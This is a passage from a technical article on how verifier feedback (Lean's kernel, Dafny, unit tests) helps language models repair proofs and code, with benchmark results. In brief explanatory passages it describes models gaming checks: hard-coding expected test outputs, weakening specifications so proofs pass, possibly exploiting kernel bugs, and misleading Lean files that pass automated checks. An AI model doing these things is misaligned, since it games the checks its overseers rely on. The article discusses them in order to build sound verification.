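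These comparisons allow more proofs with repair, since one attempt can contain up to three and 32 attempts up to 96. Without repair, the model solved 89.8% of MiniF2F in 64 attempts and 90.5% in 128. Measured by the number of proofs, repair was therefore no better than fresh sampling on this benchmark. It does look better when measured by tokens, since the limit per attempt was 40,000 with repair and 30,000 without.

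On PutnamBench, extra sampling probably can't explain the gain. When Li and colleagues later ran the same model without repair, increasing the attempts from 64 to 256 raised the number of solved problems only from 32 to 41.

Lin and colleagues also allowed up to five rounds of repair on MiniF2F. With 32 attempts, the model solved 92.7% of the problems, about the same as the 92.2% it solved with 8,192 attempts and no repair. Removing Lean's error messages from the prompt lowered the score significantly, so the details in the messages helped more than just knowing that a proof had failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered the score slightly.

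### Isolating the failing part

Rewriting a long proof can break the parts that already worked. *APOLLO* (2025) describes a system that works on the failing parts separately. It cleans up syntax errors, tries automatic solvers on what still fails, and has a language model write separate proofs for whatever remains. It can repeat this process on the new proofs. With five models on MiniF2F, the system raised accuracy while using 10 to 100 times fewer samples. These gains come from the whole system, and the automatic solvers may have contributed much of them.

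Lin and colleagues tried a narrower version. When a proof failed, a Lean tactic called `extract_goal` turned the unsolved goal into a separate theorem, with the facts available at that point as assumptions. The model proved this theorem, and the program put the result back into the original proof. On MiniF2F, this gained one to two percentage points over ordinary sampling at a comparable budget.

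Isolation only works if the failing goal is provable. In the divisibility example, isolating the goal would have left the model trying to derive False from *n* + 1 ≥ 1, which is impossible. One safeguard is to have the model try to prove the goal's negation as well. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues turned unsolved goals into training problems, they included the negation of each goal in case the goal itself was false.

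### Training on artificial failures

*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) introduces APRIL, a dataset of failing Lean proofs and their corrections. Public collections of Lean proofs contain almost no failed drafts, so the researchers altered 39,492 proofs that Lean accepted to produce 260,125 versions that failed. They made about 60% of these by replacing one theorem in the proof with a similar one, and others by replacing tactics. For the rest, a language model rewrote one line or everything after a randomly chosen line. Each example pairs a failing proof and Lean's messages with the original proof and an explanation of the error.

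The table shows the percentage of 1,835 test failures that each model repaired in a single attempt. "After" means after training on APRIL.

| Model | All failures | Replaced theorem | Replaced tactic | Rewritten line | Rewritten ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 27.4 | 26.8 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, before | 15.5 | 12.7 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
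| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, after | 34.6 | 36.8 | 41.7 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, no APRIL training | 26.8 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 28.5 | 32.6 |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed a prover eight times its size, but this result depends heavily on the mix of errors. For the 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover, training more than doubled the repair rate on replaced theorems and tactics but made almost no difference on errors written by a language model. On those errors, the 32-billion-parameter prover without the training did best. These test groups are small (200 and 144 failures), but most errors in a real revision loop are written by a model.

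The test is also easier than real use in one respect, because every failing proof started as a correct one. Wang and colleagues did not try removing Lean's messages, so their results measure the value of the training but can't isolate the value of the feedback.

The Qwen model repaired fewer failures when it also learned to write explanations than when it learned only to repair, which gave a repair rate of 31.2%. However, DeepSeek repaired 29% of failures with explanations from the trained Qwen model, compared with 4% with explanations from the untrained one. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) found in *Fix, Not Just Resample* that the repair-only version can also help by fixing single steps during a proof search.

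### Training on a prover's own failures

Li and colleagues trained provers on their own failed proofs. The "compression" in their paper's title refers to how Lean maps a huge variety of failed proofs to a small set of error messages. Because the same messages recur across problems, a model may be able to learn a repair on one problem and apply it to another.

For each training theorem, Li and colleagues paired a prover's failed proof with a successful one and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to get from the first to the second. The trained model then attempted more problems, and they trained it again on the repairs that worked. In total, they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on about 11,200 repairs, far fewer than APRIL contains, along with an equal number of proofs that had succeeded directly.

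Each repair prompt contains only the latest failed proof, with each error message inserted at the line where the error occurred. In a small test with one new proof and one repair per problem, this placement solved 284 of 477 problems, while putting all the messages at the end solved 246 after the same amount of training. Writing two new proofs per problem, without any repair, solved 277.

During use, the program either starts again or repairs one of the earlier failures on each attempt. The simplest version chooses among these options at random, so the expected number of fresh starts in *n* attempts is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is only about 6 when *n* is 256. A second version uses another trained model to estimate which option is most promising. The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved, out of 660, with 256 attempts each.

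| Method | 8-billion-parameter prover | 32-billion-parameter prover |
|---|---|---|
| Original prover, new proofs only | 10 | 41 |
| Extra training on direct proofs, new proofs only | 16 | 44 |
| Repair training, random choice | 21 | 104 |
| Repair training, learned choice | 25 | 110 |

Part of the gain came without repair training. With 64 attempts, the original 32-billion-parameter prover solved 32 problems by writing new proofs and 46 when it could also repair failed ones. Repair training raised this to 63. Repairs also took fewer tokens to write. With 256 attempts and random choice, total output fell from 925 million tokens to 476 million, although input rose from 54 million to 510 million because every repair prompt includes a failed proof.

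On MiniF2F, with 64 attempts, the larger prover's score rose only from 84.4% to 86.9%, and random choice brought no gain. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which every failed proof of a given problem is equally repairable. Under this model, repair helps only if it is more likely to succeed than a new proof. The original provers could already solve most MiniF2F problems within a few attempts, so repair could add little.

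These are small models, and larger closed systems do far better. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a system called Aleph solved 668 problems on a slightly larger version of PutnamBench, with a listed budget of $1,400.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean on a much larger scale when dozens of its Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of the first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so only the formalization was new. It took 11 days, 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 tokens for each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof.

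Several early attempts failed. The agents had some success at first but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Lean could check individual proofs but gave the agents no guidance on what to prove next. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a Columbia University group's platform that maintains a graph of linked theorem statements.

On Prove2Me, an agent can prove a theorem from simpler ones before anyone has proved the simpler ones, so a failed check concerns one theorem and its proof instead of millions of lines. Like isolating a failing goal, this carries the risk that one of the simpler statements may be false. An agent trying to prove a false statement would keep getting error messages without learning that the task was impossible.

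Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, describes a false statement that got past one reviewer on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. Such reviews are far less reliable than Lean, but a false statement that passes them only wastes effort, because Lean should still reject every attempt to prove it.

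Some errors were much more mundane. On the ninth day, a file failed with the message "Ambiguous term". An agent traced the error to two objects called Gamma in Mathlib, Lean's main library, one a family of groups and the other a function on complex numbers. Its solution was to use the full name or a different notation.

Prove2Me checked theorems one at a time, so it could not rule out a circle in which two theorems each relied on the other. The agents planned a final recheck to recompile everything from source, look for circles and confirm that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic also lists two independent external checkers. Such precautions are sensible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that could make a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem appear valid.

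### Using Lean on new mathematics

Lean's feedback can also help before a proof is finished. Anthropic reports that many of Claude's recent new results came with a formal proof developed in parallel. Claude appears to use the unfinished formal proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

The startup Axiom Math has a system, AxiomProver, that translates problems from ordinary language into Lean and proves them (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted the company's proofs, along with articles written by people.

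When agents formalize an argument written for people, an unsolved goal can mean that they translated a step badly or that the step was wrong in the original. Lean's message can look the same in both cases, so somebody has to check the mathematics to tell which it is. If the original is wrong, the agents need a new argument for that step. The proof that Wiles first presented in 1993 had a gap of this kind. He spent a year trying to fix it before he realized that an approach he had discarded earlier would work.

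## Checking that a proved statement says what was meant

When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in its file and the files it imports. The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one somebody intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such proofs, gives the example of translating Fermat's Last Theorem as *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This statement is false in Lean because its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

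A mistake that makes the formal statement unprovable does little harm, because Lean will reject every attempted proof. It is more dangerous to make the statement too weak, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Keeping only the statements that a model can prove may increase the share that are mistranslated. Suppose 10% of a model's translations are too weak, and the model can prove 90% of those but only 30% of the faithful ones. Weak statements then make up 25% of the proved theorems. If the problems are so hard that the model proves only 1% of the faithful statements, weak ones make up 91%. An unexpectedly easy proof of a hard theorem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

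### How a valid proof can mislead

**Contradictory hypotheses.** Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem anything (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x > 3) (h₂ : x < 2) : x = 100 := by omega
```

A theorem about every integer that is both above 3 and below 2 is true whatever it concludes, because no such integer exists. Listing the axioms behind a proof doesn't reveal that the theorem's conditions are impossible to meet. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a Lean user assumed that 1 = 2, proved that 3 = 4, and got the reply "no axioms".

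The best way to check that a theorem's hypotheses don't contradict each other is to find an example that satisfies all of them. A model can also keep the hypotheses, negate the conclusion and try to prove the new statement. If Lean accepts proofs of both statements, the hypotheses contradict each other. If the model fails to prove the new statement, the hypotheses may still be contradictory.

**Unfamiliar arithmetic.** Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero:

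```lean
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (3 : ℤ) - 5 = -2 := by norm_num
```

The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but it is trivially true in Lean if *a* and *b* are natural numbers. Division has similar traps, since 7 / 2 is 3 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives 0. A reader can catch these errors by checking each variable's type and working through a few small cases, including zero. The usual fix for subtraction is to use integers or add the hypothesis that *b* ≤ *a*.

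A Lean file can mislead by altering a definition, for example by defining a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, which makes 1 prime. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to test such tricks. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one treats 1 as prime and one contains no trick. All seven compile. Three of the misleading files change a definition or a type, and they passed every automated check, including one by a separately written kernel. Only a person or model that reads the definitions can catch them.

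Definitions from Mathlib help where they exist, because experts have checked them. To check a new definition, the author can prove a few familiar facts from it, such as that 2 is prime and 1 is not.

**Added axioms and unfinished steps.** Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, even a false one:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem bad : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms bad
```

The last line lists everything the proof assumes, including `shortcut`. It also includes `sorryAx` if the proof is unfinished, even when the gap is in an earlier theorem in another file. Searching the model's file for `sorry` would miss a gap like that. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

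An automated loop should compare a theorem's axiom list with Lean's three standard axioms, not with the list from an earlier run. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, found that `Classical.choice` had appeared in the axiom lists of eight theorems after a Lean update. The theorems' meaning had not changed.

**Bypassing the kernel or changing the theorem.** Lean files can run arbitrary code, and some code can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. `lean4checker` catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. A model that writes the whole file could also replace a hard theorem with an easier one of the same name. To prevent this, the builder can write the statement in a separate, trusted file. `comparator` then compiles the model's proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it and confirms that it proves the trusted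 statement.

The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes. It also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and any revision loop that rewards a model for passing the check poses a similar risk. It therefore seems sensible to run comparator on every proof that such a loop accepts.

### Bugs in the kernel

Until 2026, kernel bugs were a minor worry for Lean users. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a bug that let the kernel accept a false theorem during the life of Lean 3, the previous major version.

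In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1 eventually gives 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated type definitions, and the false proof hid an invalid expression there. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving a report with a short proof of False.

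Comparator would not have helped, because it relied on the same kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because that version had an unrelated bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied the relevant part of that kernel's design, and a separate program gives much less protection when it is copied from another.

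Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is sceptical about the value of an independent kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs often fail in different places, but not how often a second kernel would catch an error for an ordinary user, because people had gone looking for those bugs.

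Lean has since made rechecking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command `lake check --paranoid`, which runs a proof through four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so its developers also translated it into Rust.

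These tools were prominently tested in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the five main theorems used only the standard axioms, and that three extra kernels, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, accepted the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the five theorems matched separately written statements and that the Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, which rules out altered definitions in Mathlib. The extra kernels were worth running because the proof used Lean 4.33.1, and the bug that Trail of Bits described affected stable versions up to and including that one.

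AI has made such bugs easier to find, and some people worry that a model will exploit one instead of proving its theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers this risk theoretical so far. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. A misleading statement can be proved without any bug, and is probably the greater risk for most self-correction loops.

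### Translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements

To translate a theorem, a person or model has to choose a type for every object, find or write the definitions, and state assumptions that a mathematician would leave implicit. Competition problems often ask for a number, so the formal statement must also include the answer. If a problem asks for the largest *n* with some property and the answer is 12, a translation that only states that 12 has the property omits the harder part, which is that no larger number has it.

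There are four main ways to test a translation.

A mathematician who knows Lean can often judge a short statement quickly by reading it. But its meaning depends on definitions that can be long. The Xena Project describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In Axiom Math's 2026 proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, the crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines. The Xena Project had not heard of anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

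According to the Xena Project, by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a list, so if a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a definition that was too broad would add extra groups to the list and make the theorem weaker. A proof is little evidence against that kind of error, so a reader with limited time should look for definitions that are too broad.

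A model can judge the translation by comparing the original statement with the formal one and explaining any difference. This takes little enough compute to run on every draft, but the judge may miss the same hidden assumption as the translator. Its input should include the full definitions as well as the theorem.

If a trusted formal statement *P* already exists, a model can check a new statement *Q* by trying to prove that the two are equivalent (*P* ↔ *Q*). But any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense. For example, "2 + 2 = 4 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is a theorem, because each side can be proved separately. A useful test therefore has to limit the proof to simple steps that turn one statement into the other.

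A model can test a translation by trying to prove the negation of the formal statement. If it succeeds, either the translation or the original theorem is wrong. In the Fermat example, the model would only need to substitute zeros. This test can't catch statements that are too weak, because those are usually true.

### A repair loop that checks meaning

*PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary language into Lean, then checks both the proof and the translation. The system finds five similar Lean proofs as examples, and a small model with 1.7 billion parameters writes a formal statement and proof. Lean checks the result and returns any errors, and a language model judges whether the formal statement means the same as the original. If either check fails, the system tries again, up to five times.

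The system's final evaluation used a stricter test than the loop. For each theorem that Lean accepted, Gemini 2.5 Pro had up to five attempts to prove it equivalent to a reference statement, using a restricted set of tactics. The table gives the percentage of 244 competition and undergraduate problems on which at least one of 32 attempts passed. Kimina-Prover is a family of models trained to write Lean proofs, and ProofBridge builds on the smallest one in the table.

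| System | Lean accepted the proof | Statement also proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, random examples | 31.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, random examples | 34.8 | 9.0 |
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B, no examples | 75.0 | 40.2 |
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B, random examples | 93.9 | 31.6 |
| Kimina-Prover 72B, no examples | 79.5 | 43.0 |
| ProofBridge | 95.5 | 62.7 |

Giving the small Kimina model random examples raised the share of problems with an accepted proof by 19 points but lowered the share with a faithful one by nearly 9. Lean's verdicts alone would have made this look like a large improvement. Compared with the same model given random examples, ProofBridge hardly changed the share of problems with an accepted proof but nearly doubled the share with a faithful one. This gain came from better examples, further training and the repair loop together.

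Results from single attempts indicate more directly how often an accepted statement is unfaithful. Without examples, the small Kimina model produced an accepted proof for 26.2% of problems, but only 9.0% of problems also passed the equivalence test, so about two-thirds of the accepted theorems failed it. The true share of unfaithful statements may be lower, because Gemini could have missed some equivalences, or higher, because even simple tactics can sometimes prove both sides of an easy equivalence separately.

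These models are all old and mostly small, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The closest figures from 2026 are for a related problem, in which the text claims more than the Lean code proves. When the website Artificial Wasteland audited its own work, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved. A much larger case came from OpenAI.

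### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

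According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean therefore never accepted the faulty argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean protected the other papers. All three came from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a random manuscript would more likely than not have been in that group even if formal checking made no difference. The better reason to trust Lean here is that its kernel would reject a proof step with the wrong sign. A wrong sign in a definition or in the theorem statement could still get through.

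*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. However, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November, the Xena Project had reported that, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

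OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every main result, and the Xena Project suspects that some formalizations were simply incomplete at the time of release. The 13% therefore measures missing coverage, not mistranslation. The other 87% could still contain subtler mismatches, although the Xena Project had no particular reason to expect any.

For any such code, the Xena Project recommends asking whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the standard axioms, and whether another kernel accepts it. Even compiling can be difficult. The reviewer's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

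A December release by OpenAI shows why the first question needs a separate answer for each claim. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture states that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which does not follow from the existence of one.

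### Programs that meet a weak specification

The same problem arises when a model proves that a program is correct. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. The programmer writes a specification, which gives the conditions on the input and what must be true of the output. The verifier turns the program and specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas a test checks only one.

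This Dafny program is supposed to sort a list:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` requires the output to be in order. The program always returns an empty list, which is in order, so it passes. Adding a second requirement excludes it:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)
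```

The output must now contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Conditions on the input can also be too strict. If no input satisfies them, any program passes, just as contradictory hypotheses make any theorem provable. Running the program on one permitted input rules this out.

Before using a specification to check a program, a builder can test it by taking an input with a known answer and checking that the specification allows the right output and rejects several wrong ones. For the input [3, 1, 2], the first version of the sorting specification correctly allows [1, 2, 3], but it also allows [] and [1, 1, 1]. The second requirement excludes both. These tests find only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for, which is also the main limit of a test suite.

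When one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can get the proof accepted during revision by weakening the specification. The safest approach is to settle the specification first, have a person review it, and let the model change only the program and the proof.

Models can now do this work on real software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. This is only one project, so we can't infer a success rate from it, and the proof shows only that the code meets its specification. A natural requirement for compression software is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that copies files without making them smaller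 would also meet that requirement.

A specification can also leave out security requirements. One search for bugs in verified Lean software found two, neither in the proved code. An attacker could use the first to make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs rely on to run. The missing requirement can be added to the specification, but finding the runtime error takes tests of the compiled program.

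## Repairing code with test results

Few programs come with a formal specification, but many come with unit tests. Suppose somebody asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has even length. The model writes:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
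```

The symbol `//` divides and rounds down, and Python counts positions from 0, so for a list of three numbers the function correctly returns the second. The loop runs two tests:

```python
def test_odd():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The first test passes. The second fails, and the test runner prints:

```
>       assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
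E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([4, 1, 3, 2])
```

The model receives this report along with the original request and its code. The sorted list is 1, 2, 3, 4, so the function returned the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. The model revises it:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
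        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

The loop then reruns both tests, because a repair can break something that worked. If the model had averaged two values for every list, the even case would have passed, but the odd case would have returned 1.5 instead of 2. The actual repair passes both tests, so the loop stops.

### What each signal reveals

Some failures give the model much more to work with than others.

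| Signal | Example | What the model learns | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or syntax error | A colon is missing after `def median(values)` | Where the unreadable code is | Whether the rest of the program works |
| Crash trace | `median([])` stops with "list index out of range" | The line that failed and the calls that led to it | What the function should do with an empty list |
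| Failed comparison | The function returned 3, and the test expected 2.5 | The input, the actual result and the expected one | Which part of the code is wrong |
| Bare fail | "The code is wrong" | That at least one test failed | Everything else |

A pass can be a false accept. With only the first test, for example, the loop would have accepted the original function.

A crash can reveal a bug without anyone working out the expected result beforehand, which a comparison requires. A fuzzer, for example, runs a program on many random or unusual inputs to see whether any of them crash it. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that this gives the model a failing input as well as a pass-or-fail result.

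For small bugs, giving a model test results helps surprisingly little compared with telling it only that the code is wrong. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models faulty Python programs to repair. The models succeeded 57.9% of the time with test results and 53.1% of the time when told only that the code was wrong. They succeeded 49.2% of the time with what the study calls compiler feedback, which came from tools such as pylint. These tools also report style problems, which may have distracted the models from the bug.

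*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) found no clear advantage for detailed feedback in Java. The bare message led to repairs for 86% of programs with logical errors, and test output led to repairs for 82%. For programs that didn't compile, the figures were 92% with the bare message and 94% with the compiler's errors, a difference of one program in 50. The faults were small, deliberate changes to working programs, which a model can often find by rereading the code, as it probably could with the median function.

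### From Self-Debug to reinforcement learning

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models run their programs, explain the code line by line and then rewrite it. The explanation step imitates rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a mistake by explaining the code to a toy duck. The models needed only a few worked examples in the prompt, and most successful repairs took no more than three rounds.

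The table gives the percentage of correct programs. MBPP is a set of short Python problems described in words, and TransCoder involves translating C++ functions into Python.

| Feedback | GPT-4, MBPP | GPT-4, TransCoder | Codex, MBPP | Codex, TransCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 72.8 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 80.4 |
| Model's own verdict, no tests run | 76.0 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 83.4 |
| Bare verdict from the tests | 78.8 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 89.3 |
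| Test output | 80.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| Test output and explanation | 80.4 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 92.5 |

On MBPP, the loop used one of each problem's three tests, and the other two stayed hidden until the final grading. On TransCoder, it used the same ten tests as the final grading, so the last three rows for TransCoder come from an oracle setting.

On MBPP, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 6.0 points when it was told only whether its code was correct, and by 7.8 points when it also saw test output. Test output made a larger difference on TransCoder, where the gains were 3.6 points without it and 11.5 with it. Over 30% of the successful repairs on TransCoder dealt with differences between programming languages, such as integer division, where dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 in C++ and −4 with Python's `//`. These differences are easy to overlook when rereading code, but a failed comparison between expected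 and actual output reveals the mistake.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a written reflection. After a failure, the model describes what went wrong and what to do differently, and its next prompt includes this note. The model also writes its own tests, up to six per problem. The method raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%.

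On 50 hard problems translated into Rust, the tests and reflections helped only when used together. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt, 60% with tests but no reflections, 52% with reflections but no tests, and 68% with both. Without tests, the loop had no way to stop early, and the model damaged programs that already worked. However, the 52% and 68% scores each differ from 60% by only four programs.

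Self-Debug and Reflexion both rely on prompting. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, used reinforcement learning to train models to act on test results. The model gets up to three attempts at a programming-contest problem. After a failed attempt, it sees the results of a few public tests. Private tests, which it never sees, help determine the reward. The score *r* is 1 if the final program passes every public and private test and −1 if it fails any, and a response without valid code costs 0.2. The full reward is

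*r* − β log(π/ρ),

where π and ρ are the probabilities of the response under the current model and the original one. The constant β sets the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

The private tests are needed because the feedback from the public tests includes the expected results. A model rewarded on public tests alone could learn to hard-code those results, for example by writing `if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5`.

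The table shows the percentage of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. Both columns allow three responses per problem.

| Model | Three independent programs | One program and up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

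Before training, revising programs worked about as well as sampling new ones, which agrees with an earlier result by Olausson and colleagues. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program again, despite the reported errors. Training the 70B model to imitate successful repairs, without reinforcement learning, didn't help either (27.2%).

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the feedback by replacing it with the results of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors, so the feedback's content mattered. But the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from trying more varied programs, which doesn't require useful feedback.

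### What running tests adds to current coding agents

A coding agent is a model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. It typically inspects the code, makes a change, runs tests and revises, deciding for itself when to do each. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents at work and found that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. The average ranged from 2 to about 19, depending on the agent and model.

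One experiment changed only whether coding agents could run the project's code. It used 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests that grade the repair. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed 63% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't run the code and 64% when it could. Running the code more than doubled its token use and nearly doubled the time it took. Across Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, the gain averaged 1.25 percentage points and was not statistically significant. An agent with a much weaker open model fixed 10% with or without running the code.

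The agents' failures help explain why. When the two commercial agents failed, their final code had passed their own checks in 81–100% of cases. In the earlier formula, this is a low *r*, because the checks missed the errors and gave the model no sign of anything to repair. The weaker model had a low *q*. Only 11% of its failures passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence that its code was wrong but couldn't fix it.

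The commercial agents also rarely needed to run code to find the bug. They edited a relevant file more than 95% of the time with or without running code. Strong models can also predict what some programs will do. *Code as Agent Harness* cites QualityFlow, in which a model works through a program as if it were the Python interpreter. On MBPP, its predictions of test results had precision and recall above 98%.

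The experiment is not enough reason for agents to stop running tests. With 200 bugs, it can't rule out a gain of a few points, and the models date from 2025. Each task also came with a written bug report, which may already have contained much of what a failing test would reveal.

Existing tests seem to help more when an agent builds on earlier changes. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests on the same project. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when they could see the tests for earlier requests. Some of that gain probably came from reading the tests, which contain names and conventions that later requests assume.

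### When the model has to write the tests

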